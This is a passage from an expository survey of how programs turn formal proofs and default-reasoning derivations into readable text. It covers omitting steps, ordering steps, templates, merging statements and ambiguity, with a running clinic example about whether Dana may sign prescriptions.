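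Most of PROVERB's omissions are harmless because the missing statement is still on the page. Two kinds rely on the reader's knowledge instead. Definitions from underlying theories never appear, and Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts* describes an operator that presents a trivial subproof as one step without its intermediate results. The program's designer decides what is trivial and which theories a reader knows.

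The rules would work less well on Dana's case. When a text has just stated S1, they would drop it as a reason for S2, and the next sentence would be roughly "Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so Dana must not sign any," which omits the reservation about the on-call record. This happens because the rules cover only the direct support of each step, and A1 is one step further back. The omission is harmless in mathematics, where an intermediate result, once proved, is as certain as the premises. A planner for default reasoning would need another rule that attaches the reservation to every later conclusion that depends on it.

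PROVERB measured distance in the text with an ad hoc count, and Huang thought that experimenting with the thresholds could make the references more natural. He also found the output too tedious compared with textbook proofs, mainly because the proofs that PROVERB receives don't mark which steps are crucial and which are details.

### Keeping only the interesting steps

Clam, a program that plans proofs by mathematical induction, does provide some of that information. Induction proves a statement for all whole numbers by showing that it holds for 0 (the base case) and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next (the step case). Clam stores the proof as a plan made of large moves like these. *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs* (Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy, 2004) describes ClamNL, which turns such plans into English and keeps only the mathematically interesting parts.

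ClamNL uses a list of what counts as interesting, which includes the theorem, the form of induction, the variable it applies to, and what each case assumes and concludes. The list excludes axioms, low-level methods, and rewriting steps that leave a formula unchanged. Some steps are partly interesting. For example, each new goal comes with a full list of current assumptions, but only a new assumption is likely to matter.

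ClamNL can also shorten a proof that contains the proof of another theorem by cutting the inner proof and treating its result as known. The number of available versions therefore depends on how many other theorems the proof uses. For the theorem that a + b = b + a, Alexoudi and colleagues show a summary that mostly describes how one would prove it, an intermediate version that relies on another theorem, and a detailed version that still leaves out many steps of the plan.

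By the test above, most of this is harmless for a reader who knows some mathematics. ClamNL drops the axioms from the argument but lists every axiom the proof used in a table at the end, so the reader loses only the record of which axiom supports which line. Cutting a subproof has a larger effect, because a theorem the program proved then looks like something the reader must accept without proof. This doesn't matter to a reader who knows the theorem, but one who doubts it needs to be told that the proof exists and where to find it.

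The classification would be riskier for Dana's case, because how interesting an item is doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on it. Every use of a default rule involves a check that no exception is on record. A designer who saw that check in thousands of derivations might well class it as routine and drop it, which would remove the only warning that the conclusion could change.

Alexoudi and colleagues tested the texts on two groups, Clam experts and people of various mathematical backgrounds who did not know the program. The participants found the proofs easy to read and similar to those in textbooks. Most thought that each version contained the right amount of information for its stated level of detail, although some wanted more steps removed. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants for a statistically representative sample. They also collected only opinions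 about the texts and did not ask anyone to fill in a step that ClamNL had left out.

### Guessing what the reader knows

ClamNL lets its user choose the level of detail, while PROVERB always uses the same assumptions about the reader. Fehrer and Horacek (1997), in *Exploiting the Addressee's Inferential Capabilities in Presenting Mathematical Proofs*, objected that proof presentation systems spell out too much that the audience could infer more naturally from a less detailed text. Their model leaves this information implicit and adapts the output to some of the audience's capabilities. It also presents the main line of a proof as chains of inferences in mathematical notation, as textbooks do.

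A short chain of inequalities shows both the benefit and the risk of leaving things out. Suppose that y is at most 3 and x is positive. Then xy ≤ 3x < 4x, and any reader used to the notation will conclude that xy < 4x without being told. But both links in the chain depend on x being positive. If x is −1 and y is 3, the chain gives −3 < −4, which is false. Leaving the condition out is harmless when the text has already given it. Otherwise a reader may take the result to hold for every x, since the notation doesn't show the condition.

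Readers can also make only so many inferences in a row, so a conclusion may surprise them even when each of four omitted steps is obvious. Walker and Rambow (1994), in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, studied a related question with simulated agents. They compared pairs that always stated their supporting reasons with pairs that left them all implicit, and varied how much of its memory an agent could reach. Whether a reason was worth including depended directly on what the listener had in mind at the time. This supports the principle but does not show where the limits lie for people, since simulated listeners have whatever memory their designers give them.

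Fiedler, in *Macroplanning with a Cognitive Architecture for the Adaptive Explanation of Proofs* (1998), proposed to model that state for each reader. His system, P.rex, uses ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that represents facts in memory and rules for using them. Each fact i has an activation, which determines how easily a person can recall it:

```
A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j · S_ji
```

B_i is the fact's base level, which decays while the person isn't using the fact. The sum adds the influence of the items j currently in use, where W_j is the weight of item j and S_ji is the strength of its association with fact i. If the total falls below a fixed threshold, the fact counts as forgotten in the model.

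P.rex receives a proof in which one statement can have several justifications, ordered from the most abstract to the least. For each statement, it chooses the most abstract justification marked as known in its model of the reader. Fiedler's example is a proof that an object a is in the union U ∪ V, given that it is in U or in V. The short justification cites a lemma about unions, and the long one applies the definition of union to each case separately. P.rex gives the lemma first. If the reader asks why the statement follows, the system lowers the lemma's base level in its model, removes the statement from the facts listed as accepted by the reader, and explains again using the two cases. The most detailed level uses only natural deduction, which the system treats as understood by everyone, so it always has an explanation to fall back on.

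P.rex was still being designed in 1998. In *Dialog-Driven Adaptation of Explanations of Proofs* (2001), Fiedler described it as a system that readers may interrupt at any time and that revises its model through a clarification dialogue.

Such a dialogue can repair only the gaps that readers notice. Suppose that P.rex held two justifications for S1, a short one that cites the closure and a longer one that adds the on-call exception and A1. P.rex might begin with "The clinic is closed, so Dana is off duty." Few people would ask why, because a closed workplace usually means a day off. This general knowledge makes the sentence easy to follow, but it also hides the missing premise. With the union lemma, both justifications started from the same premise, so the shorter one omitted only detail. A system that switches between levels could guard against this problem by requiring every level of a justification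 to name the same leaves.

The harmless-omission test depends on a guess about the reader, which can be wrong. A text written for Dana's manager may leave out F1 and then reach an auditor who doesn't know where Dana works. A reader may be able to rebuild a step but not bother, or may rebuild S1 as a plain fact when the derivation supports it only as far as the record goes. A reader's background can also interfere with following a proof. Before their main experiment, Borgwardt and colleagues used practice examples that included the statement that every vegetarian is a person. Some participants considered plant-eating animals to be vegetarians, and people who disagreed with a premise in this way stopped attending to how the conclusion followed from it.

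### What readers can follow and what they prefer

*Generating Natural Language Explanations for Entailments in Ontologies* (Nguyen, 2013) replaced part of this guesswork by measuring how readily people understand individual deduction rules. An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a field and the relations between them, and the standard language for writing one is the Web Ontology Language (OWL). Developers sometimes need to see why their ontology implies something they never intended. Nguyen collected inferences from a corpus of existing ontologies, reduced them to a set of deduction rules, put the rules into English and gave people test problems for each, with control questions to check the answers. A rule's *facility index* is the proportion of people who answer its problems correctly.

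Nguyen then used the indexes of single rules to predict how understandable a longer inference would be, and compared the predictions with the proportion of correct answers and the difficulty people reported. The aim was to let a program choose the easiest of several explanations. Nguyen also devised special explanations for the rules that proved hard and tested them in two further studies.

One of the rules that are hard to understand concerns the type of value that a property can take. Suppose an ontology states that every patient has a date of birth stored as text, and also that dates of birth are never text. It follows that there are no patients. Each premise is simple, but the conclusion is hard to accept, probably because people read the clash as a data-entry mistake and want to correct one of the statements. Under the logic, both statements are true, so the category must be empty. A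 program that left this step out as a detail would confuse most readers.

A facility index is therefore a better basis for deciding what to omit than a designer's idea of what is obvious, but it covers less than the harmless-omission test. It measures whether people understand a step whose premises they can see, so it helps with omissions like that of S1. It does not measure whether they would notice a missing premise like A1. It also does not depend on whether the program used the rule, so an invented explanation made of easy rules would score well.

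The experiment by Borgwardt and colleagues looked at detail directly by comparing long and short versions of formal proofs, drawn as trees, and of proofs in English. The 16 participants were students who knew some logic, and they first watched a ten-minute introduction to description logic, on which OWL is based. During a video call, each then worked through four proofs on medical subjects, one in each format. They explained each proof aloud as they read, then rated its difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). At the end they ranked the four formats.

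All the proofs had strange conclusions. In one, the ontology implied that there are no cell cultures. The proof's premises were that a cell culture contains cells and nothing else, that it is a material object, that every material object contains an atom, that cells are compounds, and that nothing is both an atom and a compound. An atom in a cell culture would have to be a cell, and therefore a compound, which is impossible. The long English version twice includes the truism that whatever is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell. The short version leaves out such truisms and merges some neighbouring steps.

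Participants rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether in English or in symbols. The effect was moderate: format, length and their interaction together explained about 14 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The final rankings, where 1 is the easiest, point the same way:

| Format | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Short formal | 1.5 |
| Short text | 2 |
| Long formal | 2 |
| Long text | 3.5 |

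Fifteen of the sixteen participants ranked the long text third or fourth. Borgwardt and colleagues report that it ranked significantly lower than the short text and the short formal proof, but that no other differences between formats were statistically significant. The rankings therefore do not establish that shortening formal proofs helps. Participants with more experience of logic tended to find the proofs easier, but experience did not change which format suited them. With sixteen participants of similar background, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. Proofs may also be the wrong starting point for people with no training in logic. *In the Heart of the Beholder*, which reports a later series of studies by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, takes the view that proofs mainly help experts and that explanations for other users need adapting.

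The one participant who preferred the long text said that redundancy helps to connect the pieces and that a feeling for language makes it easier to spot inconsistencies. This matters for checking because shortening a text removes that redundancy.

These results are about perceived difficulty and preference. A logic expert also watched the recordings and scored each participant's understanding from 1 to 3, but the published analysis relies on the participants' own ratings and rankings. The experiment did not test the omission of premises, because every sheet listed the relevant statements of the ontology above the proof, in symbols and in English. Even readers of the shortest version had all the premises, unlike someone who reads the text about Dana without A1. Readers would probably rate that text no harder than the faithful one, since it is shorter and has one condition fewer to keep in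 mind.

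## Putting a branching proof into one order

After a program decides which steps and premises to keep, it has to put them in a sequence, because people read one sentence after another. A derivation has branches and requires only that each step come after its inputs, so it doesn't determine a single order. Choosing one order for the text is called *linearization*.

Dana's derivation has seven items, which can stand in 5,040 different orders. Most of these break the requirement, for example by stating that Dana is off duty before mentioning the clinic. The orders that respect it are easy to count:

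```
S2 depends on everything else, so it comes last      1 way
S1 follows F1, F2, R1 and A1, in any order           4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways
R2 goes before, between or after those five items    6 places

Total                                                1 × 24 × 6 = 144
```

So one order in 35 is logically acceptable. Here are two of the 144, with one sentence for each item:

| F1, F2, R1, A1, S1, R2, S2 | R2, R1, A1, F1, F2, S1, S2 |
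|---|---|
| Dana works at the clinic. | Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions. |
| The clinic is closed on 17 May. | Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless on call. |
| Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless on call. | Nothing recorded says Dana is on call. |
| Nothing recorded says Dana is on call. | Dana works at the clinic. |
| So, as far as the record shows, Dana is off duty on 17 May. | The clinic is closed on 17 May. |
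| Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions. | So, as far as the record shows, Dana is off duty on 17 May. |
| So, as far as the record shows, Dana must not sign any that day. | So, as far as the record shows, Dana must not sign prescriptions that day. |

The left-hand text is easier to follow because the rule about signing appears just before the step that depends on it. In the right-hand text the rule comes first, before the reader knows why it matters, and five sentences separate it from the conclusion that depends on it. Neither order is logically better, so a program needs further rules for choosing between them.

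### How PROVERB chooses an order

Programs have long had rules for ordering proofs. According to Huang, Daniel Chester's EXPOUND of 1976 put proofs into a sophisticated order, although it then translated each step separately with templates. PROVERB's macroplanner, the component that orders the proof, plans the large parts in advance and chooses each step within a part based on what it has just presented.

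The planner starts with the whole proof as its task and looks for a stored pattern that fits the task's shape, such as an argument by cases or by contradiction. If it finds one, it splits the task into smaller proofs and applies the same procedure to each. If no pattern fits, it presents a single further step and looks for a pattern again. The pattern for an argument by cases, for example, first establishes that one of the two cases must hold, then presents the first case and then the second, even if the prover found them in another order. When a step applies a definition with several conditions, a pattern presents the conditions in the order the definition lists them.

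Sometimes a task has several parts and no pattern settles their order. Huang (1994), in *Human Oriented Proof Presentation*, gives three principles for this situation, in order of priority:

1. Present the parts in the order in which someone would have planned them while finding the proof. PROVERB has to guess this order, because its input does not contain it.
2. Continue with whatever is closest to the last statement.
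3. Present shorter parts before longer ones. Huang takes this from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, who argued that a writer who leaves a branch for later has to remember to return to it, and that a short detour makes this easier.

The third principle would put R2 first in Dana's case, since R2 is a single statement and S1 brings four others with it. The right-hand column above uses this order. The writer doesn't have to leave a branch pending, but the reader has to remember R2 until the end.

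Planning by parts also keeps each part together on the page. If S1 and its inputs must stay together, R2 must come either before all five items or after them, which leaves 48 of the 144 orders. PROVERB would allow only six, because it mentions a definition or rule in the same sentence as the step that applies it. R1 would appear with S1 and R2 with S2, leaving only F1, F2 and A1 to arrange in the opening sentence.

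For the choice of a single step, PROVERB uses the *local focus*, which is the statement it has just made. Huang's example is a small proof with two branches about the objects a, b and c. One branch infers Q(a, b) from P(a, b) alone. The other needs both P(a, b) and S(c) to infer R(b, c). A last step joins the two results into a single statement.

Suppose that S(c) appears earlier in the text and P(a, b) is the latest statement. Q(a, b) and R(b, c) could both come next, because all their premises have already been stated. PROVERB compares the objects in each candidate with a and b, the objects in the latest statement. Q(a, b) mentions only a and b, while R(b, c) shares only b and brings back c. PROVERB therefore presents Q(a, b) first, since people tend to keep talking about the objects they have just mentioned.

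The comparison gives every object in the last statement equal weight, which Huang called a severe restriction. The principles describe how writers behave, but this does not show that readers understand the resulting order best. Huang notes that several sequences usually work for the same proof and uses a style setting to choose among them.

### Conclusion first or premises first

All 144 orders put premises before conclusions. Reversing any of them gives an order that starts with S2 and puts every statement before its support, so there are also 144 of these. One of them leads to this text:

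> As far as the record shows, Dana must not sign prescriptions on 17 May, because nobody off duty may sign any and Dana appears to be off duty. Dana works at the clinic, which is closed that day, and staff of a closed clinic are off duty unless on call. There is no record that Dana is on call, so the program treats Dana as off duty.

A pharmacist can learn the conclusion and its reservation from the first line alone, but would have to read the premises-first text to the end.

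Experiments on short arguments favour this order. Britt and Larson (2003), in *Constructing representations of arguments*, ran three experiments with two-clause arguments, each with a claim and a reason. Participants read the arguments faster when the claim came first, whether or not the reason began with a conjunction such as "because". They also recalled claim-first arguments more accurately, and claims better than reasons. They recognised claims partly by words such as modal verbs and qualifiers, so "must not" and "as far as the record shows" might help readers of Dana's text to spot the conclusion. However, a proof can have dozens of steps, and most of its statements are both a claim and a reason for a later claim.

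The order of premises can matter even in a single step. Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997) compared two kinds of inference from a rule of the form "if p then q". In *modus ponens*, one learns p and infers q. In *modus tollens*, one learns that q is false and infers that p is false. In the first of eight experiments, stating the fact before the rule made no difference to modus ponens, but participants drew significantly more valid conclusions for modus tollens. Later experiments found no such effect for rules worded "p only if q".

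S2 is an instance of modus ponens, so it probably doesn't matter whether R2 or S1 comes first. The order could matter if the program used R2 in reverse, inferring that Dana is not off duty on 20 May because Dana may sign then. The text would then do better to state the fact about 20 May first. PROVERB's rebuilt proofs contain contraposed definitions, which have the same form. Premise order did not significantly affect the well-known fallacies, such as inferring p from "if p then q" and q, so a careful order will not stop someone from thinking that Dana may sign whenever Dana is on duty, which R2 does not imply.

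*Ordering of Information in Conditional Reasoning* varied the order of the premises and the position of the conclusion, and asked participants to judge whether each argument was valid. These experiments all measured reading time, recall or logical judgement. None tested faithfulness or asked readers which premises they thought a derivation had used. Huang's evidence for PROVERB is weaker still, consisting of a remark that its texts were "basically accepted by the community of automated reasoning".

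### False dependence

A reader who meets the word "so" will usually look for the reason in the sentence before it. In 24 of the 144 orders, that sentence is R2 when the conclusion is S1, which does not depend on R2 at all:

> No record lists Dana as on call. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions. So, as far as the record shows, Dana is off duty on 17 May.

A reader might take this to mean that Dana is off duty because Dana may not sign, which reverses R2. Keeping S1 together with its inputs removes this error, but a milder one remains, because only one of S1's four inputs can be next to it. If that input is A1, the text seems to imply that anyone not on call is off duty, and if it is F2, the closure seems to settle the matter without exception. Changing the order only changes which premise is overemphasized, so the wording has to make clear that the conclusion depends on all four, for instance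 with "these four points together imply".

The small proof with P and Q has the same problem. PROVERB presents R(b, c) after Q(a, b), but R(b, c) depends on P(a, b) and S(c). A text reading "P(a, b), so Q(a, b), so R(b, c)" would wrongly imply that R(b, c) follows from Q(a, b).

PROVERB's text about groups shows how this affects the word "because". As before, U is a smaller group inside F, e is the unit of U, 1 is the unit of F, and u is a member of U. The proof shows that e and 1 both solve the equation u * X = u. Each of these two steps has four premises of the same form:

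| Step | Premises | Premise after "because" |
|---|---|---|
| e solves the equation | u * e = u; u is in F; e is in F; F is a semigroup | u * e = u |
| 1 solves the equation | u * 1 = u; u is in F; 1 is in F; F is a semigroup | u is in F |

(A semigroup is a set with an operation that satisfies fewer conditions than a group.) Huang explains the second choice by distance in the text: PROVERB left out u * 1 = u because it had stated that only two sentences earlier, and included "u is in F" because its last mention was five sentences back. The word "because" therefore marks the premise that the reader is most likely to have forgotten, which need not be the most important one. Someone comparing the two sentences would wrongly think that the steps have different grounds, and a reader who uses the text to find out which premise to doubt could easily pick the wrong one.

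"Because" can also give either the cause of something in the world or a person's reason for believing it. "Dana is off duty on 17 May because the clinic is closed" works either way, since closing the clinic does free its staff. "Dana is off duty because no record lists Dana as on call" suggests that the missing entry causes Dana to be off duty, but it is only the program's reason for concluding this. The inference about 20 May is more misleading, because "Dana is on duty because Dana may sign" presents the permission as the cause of the shift, when the permission depends on the shift. Writers can avoid the problem by using "because" to explain the program's conclusion, as in "the program concludes that Dana is off duty because it found no on-call entry".

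### Assumptions that seem to outlast their use

A derivation can make an assumption for a few lines and then drop it. Suppose that the record says Dana has leave on 18 May but leaves open which kind. Let the rules be strict: staff on annual leave have no key card, staff without a key card are off duty, and staff on study leave are off duty. The program argues by cases, and the bars mark the lines that hold only under an assumption:

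```
1.   Dana is on annual leave or on study leave     record
2. | Dana is on annual leave                       assumption
3. | Dana has no key card                          from 2
4. | Dana is off duty                              from 3
5. | Dana is on study leave                        assumption
6. | Dana is off duty                              from 5
7.   Dana is off duty                              from 1, 2–4 and 5–6
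8.   Dana must not sign prescriptions              from 7 and R2
```

Line 3 holds only if Dana is on annual leave. A text can present every line in a permissible order and still hide this:

> On 18 May Dana is on annual leave or on study leave. Suppose it is annual leave. Staff on annual leave have no key card, so Dana has no key card. Staff without a key card are off duty, so Dana is off duty. Staff on study leave are off duty too. So Dana is off duty and must not sign prescriptions that day.

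This text doesn't show where the assumption about annual leave ends, so readers may draw conclusions that the derivation doesn't support. A receptionist may conclude that anyone using Dana's key card on 18 May has stolen it. Another reader may make the opposite mistake and think that the ban on signing applies only if the leave is annual leave, because the last sentence still seems to fall under "suppose".

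PROVERB has fixed sentences for a proof by cases. It opens the first case with "First, let us consider the first case by assuming F" and the second with "Next, we consider the second case by assuming G", where F and G stand for the two assumptions. The second sentence also closes the first case. In the explicit style, PROVERB begins with a sentence saying that the two cases will be treated separately. These sentences would keep the missing key card inside the first case. However, the text ends with the second case, and PROVERB then marks the overall conclusion as stated without printing a sentence for it. In Dana's example, "Dana is off duty" would appear once under each assumption but never as a conclusion that holds without either, and the reader would have to notice that line 7 follows.

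A safer text states the rules before making any assumption, keeps each assumption inside one "if" sentence, and says when the conclusion no longer depends on either:

> Staff on annual leave have no key card, and staff without a key card are off duty. Staff on study leave are also off duty. On 18 May Dana is on one of these two kinds of leave. If it is annual leave, Dana has no key card and so is off duty. If it is study leave, Dana is also off duty. Either way, Dana is off duty. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so Dana must not sign any that day.

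The rules are better moved to the front because a rule stated after "suppose" can look like another assumption. A case that takes a line or two fits in an "if" sentence, but a longer case needs its own paragraph. PROVERB's text about groups does this by starting new paragraphs roughly where the larger parts of the proof divide.

That proof also contains a temporary assumption. After showing that U has at least one member, PROVERB writes "Now suppose that u is such an X" and reasons about u until it reaches e = 1. The version Huang printed in 1994 ends by stating that the conclusion does not depend on the choice of u. The 1997 version omits this sentence, although the derivation still contains the corresponding step. The omission is harmless because e = 1 does not mention u, so it does not leave the reader with a false statement about u. The missing key card is different because it is a statement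 about Dana that people could act on.

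## Turning formulas into sentences

A list of formulas in a good order is still not a text, because each formula needs words. The simplest tool is a *template*, a stored sentence pattern with slots that a program fills from the formula. For the clinic, a programmer might write "x is off duty on d" for OffDuty(x, d) and "x may sign prescriptions on d" for MaySign(x, d). The logical signs need templates too, but only a handful:

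| Formula | Template |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A and B |
| A ∨ B | A or B |
| A → B | if A, then B |
| ¬A | it is not the case that A |
| ∀x A | for every x, A |
| ∃x A | there is an x such that A |

The slots A and B can hold sentences that other templates have produced, so a program can work through a formula of any size from the inside out. R2 becomes:

> For every x, for every d, if x is off duty on d, then it is not the case that x may sign prescriptions on d.

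This version is exact but tedious, at 26 words. "Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions" takes six, but it leaves the reader to assume that the person is off duty on the day of signing. Simple templates also produce bad grammar. For example, a pattern with a fixed "is" gives "Dana and Robin is off duty". Cyc also generates its English from templates, at two levels of paraphrase.

### Merging statements and choosing words

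Most practical text generators have a *sentence planning* stage, according to the 1995 paper *NLG vs. Templates*. This stage merges statements, chooses words, and decides when a pronoun can replace a name. The paper's example describes a house in five short sentences, each with one fact. Planning turns four of them into "John owns a large white house on Sullivan Street" and the fifth into "It is next to the school".

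The result reads far better but has lost some information. The original mentioned an elementary school, and the new text mentions only a school. "It" probably means the house but could mean the street. A generator has to estimate whether the reader will pick the right one, much as PROVERB estimates whether a reader still remembers a reason. Huang drew this comparison, noting that both choices depend on what the context has made available.

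PROVERB's first texts were mechanical because the program gave every step its own sentence and followed the structure of every formula. Huang and Fiedler (1996), in *Paraphrasing and Aggregating Argumentative Text Using Text Structure*, describe the microplanner that improved them. It builds a tree in which each part of the future sentence has a grammatical type, such as clause or noun phrase. The fact that two lines are parallel can be written as a clause, "C1 and C2 are parallel", or as a noun phrase, "the parallelism of C1 and C2". "Since" needs a clause after it, and "because of" needs a noun phrase. The program uses the types to choose the version that fits the connective, so it never prints "because of C1 and C2 are parallel".

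Huang and Fiedler were still experimenting with rules for choosing among paraphrases. One rule was to vary the general connectives but keep technical terms constant, so that readers recognise a concept when it returns. Keeping technical terms constant is sound for any proof text, but varying the connectives is riskier because they show how the steps are linked. PROVERB treats "Since A, B" and "A leads to B" as two wordings of the same causal relation. "The missing entry leads to Dana being off duty" presents a reason for concluding that Dana is off duty as the cause of her being off duty, a confusion that "because" can also create.

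The microplanner has eleven rules for merging statements, including these:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| F is a set. G is a set. | F and G are sets. |
| F is a set. F is a subset of G. | The set F is a subset of G. |
| If P, then C. If Q, then C. | If P or Q, then C. |

None of these changes alters the logical content. A fourth kind of rule joins steps into a chain. If the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next, the program omits that conclusion from the list of reasons and connects the steps with a phrase such as "thus establishing".

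Merging can still obscure how steps depend on each other. In Huang and Fiedler's longest example, seven statements become two sentences. Two of the seven are the inferences that a is in G and that b is in G. Both use the premise that F is a subset of G, so the program merges them into one inference with three premises and two conclusions, although each conclusion depends on only two of the premises. Mathematicians will see at once which premises support which conclusion. The clinic's version would be "No record lists Dana or Robin as on call, so both are off duty." If Robin turns out to be on call, only Robin's status changes, but the sentence presents both conclusions as depending on both premises.

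Systems differ in how many statements they combine. *Conciseness through Aggregation in Text Generation* describes PLANDoc, which summarises engineers' planning sessions and combines as many related messages as it can to get the shortest text. The planner in *Specifying and Verbalising Answer Set Programs in Controlled Natural Language* (2018) puts logic programs into English and merges at most three basic statements in the predicate of a sentence.

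### One tree and a grammar for each language

PROVERB's designers worked out wordings for the concepts they needed. A newer system, Informath, has rules for every expression of a formal language called Dedukti. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta 2026) presents it as a tool for *informalization*, translation from a formal language into ordinary mathematical prose. Informath can take input from the proof checkers Agda, Lean and Rocq because other software converts their files into Dedukti. Dedukti has only a few kinds of expression, so a limited set of rules can cover all of it.

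Informath first turns the Dedukti formula into an *abstract tree*, which records what kind of phrase each part is, such as an adjective applied to a subject. It contains no words of any particular language. A separate grammar for each language then turns the tree into text. For the assumption that the numbers a and c are both odd, the output is:

| Language | Text |
|---|---|
| English | Assume that a and c are odd |
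| French | Supposons que a et c sont impairs |
| German | Nimm an, dass a und c ungerade sind |
| Swedish | Anta att a och c är udda |

The English grammar uses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is plural. The French grammar also has to track gender, and the German grammar also has to track case. A library that covers the basic grammar of about 40 languages handles most of this, so adapting Informath to a new topic usually only requires a list that pairs each new formal name with a phrase. For example, the entry for divisibility offers "#1 divides #2" and "#2 is divisible by #1", where #1 and #2 stand for the arguments.

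Informath first produces text close to the template version of R2. Ten rounds of rewriting then generate alternatives, often thousands for one statement. One rewriting can make another possible. For example, "for all numbers x, x is even or x is odd" becomes "for all numbers x, x is even or odd". Because x now appears only once after the opening phrase, the sentence can then become "every number is even or odd".

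Informath ranks the alternatives by a penalty, which adds up several counts, each multiplied by a weight w that the user can set:

```
penalty = w1 × tree size  +  w2 × tree depth  +  w3 × characters  +  w4 × words
        + w5 × places where two symbolic parts meet
        + w6 × sentences that open with a symbol
        + w7 × alternative grammatical readings
```

The last term makes ambiguity one penalty among others. "Dana is trained and on call or on leave" can be grouped in two ways. Adding "either" before "on call" leaves only one, but makes the sentence longer by one word and seven characters, counting the space. If the tree stays about the same size, the clearer sentence scores better only when w7 is greater than w4 + 7 × w3. With other weights, Informath would rank the ambiguous one higher.

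Because the rules cover the whole of Dedukti, every formula gets at least one text. Ranta also requires that every alternative lead back to the formula it came from. If t is the original tree, NLG(t) the set of alternatives, and *semantics* a fixed procedure that translates an alternative back, the condition is:

```
NLG(t) ⊆ { t′ | semantics(t′) = t }
```

A language model offers no such guarantee, which is one point in the dispute between rule-based and neural rendering. But the condition applies to trees, and readers see only words. A sentence with two readings has two trees and satisfies the condition if one of them is correct. Ranta allows fewer alternatives than the condition would, partly to avoid misleading wording.

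The guarantee also depends on the list of phrases. If someone enters "#1 is divisible by #2" for a relation that means "#1 divides #2", every text that uses the relation will be wrong. Ranta answers that people can check a limited list once, whereas they would have to check a language model's output every time. He concedes that no program can check informalization the way a proof checker checks a formal proof.

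So far the method works well mainly for statements and definitions. Ranta describes the treatment of proofs as largely unfinished, because a grammar does not determine how to order the steps or which ones to leave out. He notes that a formal proof is 10 to 20 times as long as an ordinary one, so a good text has to drop at least 90 per cent of it.

Informath would handle R2 easily, since it contains only "for every", "if" and "not". R1 is harder because Informath has no logical word for a default. Somebody would have to define a new formal name for it and write the phrase that expresses it, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate that phrase is.

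### Sentences with two readings

The sentence "Every nurse checked a drug" could come from either of two formulas:

```
1. ∀x (Nurse(x) → ∃y (Drug(y) ∧ Checked(x, y)))    each nurse checked some drug or other
2. ∃y (Drug(y) ∧ ∀x (Nurse(x) → Checked(x, y)))    every nurse checked one and the same drug
```

Suppose there are three nurses, and Ana checked the insulin, Ben the morphine and Cleo the aspirin. Formula 1 is true and formula 2 is false. If the derivation contains formula 1, a pharmacist who reads the sentence as formula 2 will believe that one drug was checked three times, when each was checked once.

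Logicians call this an ambiguity of *quantifier scope*. The template version, "For every nurse x, there is a drug y such that x checked y", doesn't have it, because the order of the opening phrases shows which one governs the other. The ambiguity comes from the same shortening that made the sentence about even and odd numbers more natural. Ranta notes that people usually, but not always, interpret quantified phrases from left to right, so he is cautious about having Informath produce sentences with two of them. One of his repairs, which is clear but sounds like a textbook, gives the first phrase its own sentence, as in "Let x be a nurse. Then x checked a drug."

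Negation causes a similar problem. Ranta asked a number of people about sentences such as "every number is not even". Some took this one to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that none are. He gives no figures, but the disagreement alone makes the sentence unsafe. At the clinic, "Every nurse is not on call" could mean that one nurse is missing from the list or that nobody is on it. Informath falls back on the longer form, "it is not the case that every nurse is on call".

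Merging predicates sometimes removes an ambiguity. In "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime", the negation may cover both halves or only the first. Once the program merges the two predicates, the sentence becomes "it is not the case that n is odd and prime", where the negation can only cover both.

A modifier in front of two nouns can also be ambiguous. Meteer and Shaked studied this in *Strategies for Effective Paraphrasing* (1988), for software that let people query a naval database in English. When a question had two meanings, the program had to show the user both in unambiguous words. Their example "forested hills and rivers" has only one sensible reading, because rivers cannot be forested, but "C1 carriers and frigates" has two, because C1 is a readiness rating that could apply to the carriers alone or to both kinds of ship.

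General knowledge settles the case of the rivers, but a proof text can rely on this only if its readers have that knowledge. A rule that "temporary nurses and doctors may not sign" gives them nothing to go on. Meteer and Shaked's strategies would repair the opening words like this:

| Intended meaning | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups are temporary | Repeat the modifier | temporary nurses and temporary doctors |
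| Only the nurses are | Change the order | doctors and temporary nurses |
| Only the nurses are | Add a quantifier | temporary nurses and all doctors |
| Only the nurses are | Move the modifier after its noun | the nurses who are temporary and the doctors |

Changing the order is the only repair that adds no words. The last repair needs its second "the", because "nurses who are temporary and doctors" could describe nurses who are also doctors. Meteer and Shaked suggest "Display all the carriers and the frigates in the Indian Ocean" to show that only the frigates have to be in that ocean, but the sentence still seems to allow both readings.

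Shortening names can make them ambiguous. An early version of the program produced phrases like "the river which is named Hudson", and a later version printed only the name. But the data included both a port and a submarine called Diego Garcia, which the shorter style made indistinguishable. In the improved version, the part of the program that interprets a question flags the ambiguous name, and the part that writes the answer adds "the port" or "the submarine" only to that name.

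### What readers infer from a choice of words

A sentence with only one grammatical reading can still mislead. From S1, a program may infer the weaker statement that somebody is off duty on 17 May, written ∃x OffDuty(x, 17 May), and print "Some of the staff are off duty on 17 May." In logic, "some" means "at least one" and does not rule out "all". But most readers would conclude that other staff are on duty, and a patient might travel to a closed clinic.

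The philosopher Paul Grice called such an inference, drawn from the writer's choice to say one thing and not another, an *implicature*. The reader assumes that a helpful writer who knew that all the staff were off duty would have written "all", so "some" suggests "not all". That assumption is reasonable when a person wrote the text, but the program printed "some" only because the formula in the derivation was ∃. A safer text is "At least one member of staff is off duty on 17 May, and possibly all are", which is nearly twice as long.

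"Or" has a similar problem. In logic, A ∨ B is true when both parts are true, but in conversation "or" often suggests that only one is. PROVERB's third merging rule in the table above can introduce this ambiguity. Two of the clinic's strict rules are that staff on study leave are off duty and that staff without a key card are off duty. Merged, they become "Staff who are on study leave or have no key card are off duty." A reader who takes "or" to mean "but not both" will think the merged rule leaves out a colleague who is on study leave and has also lost her card, although each original rule clearly covers her. Adding "or both" fixes the sentence but makes it sound legalistic.

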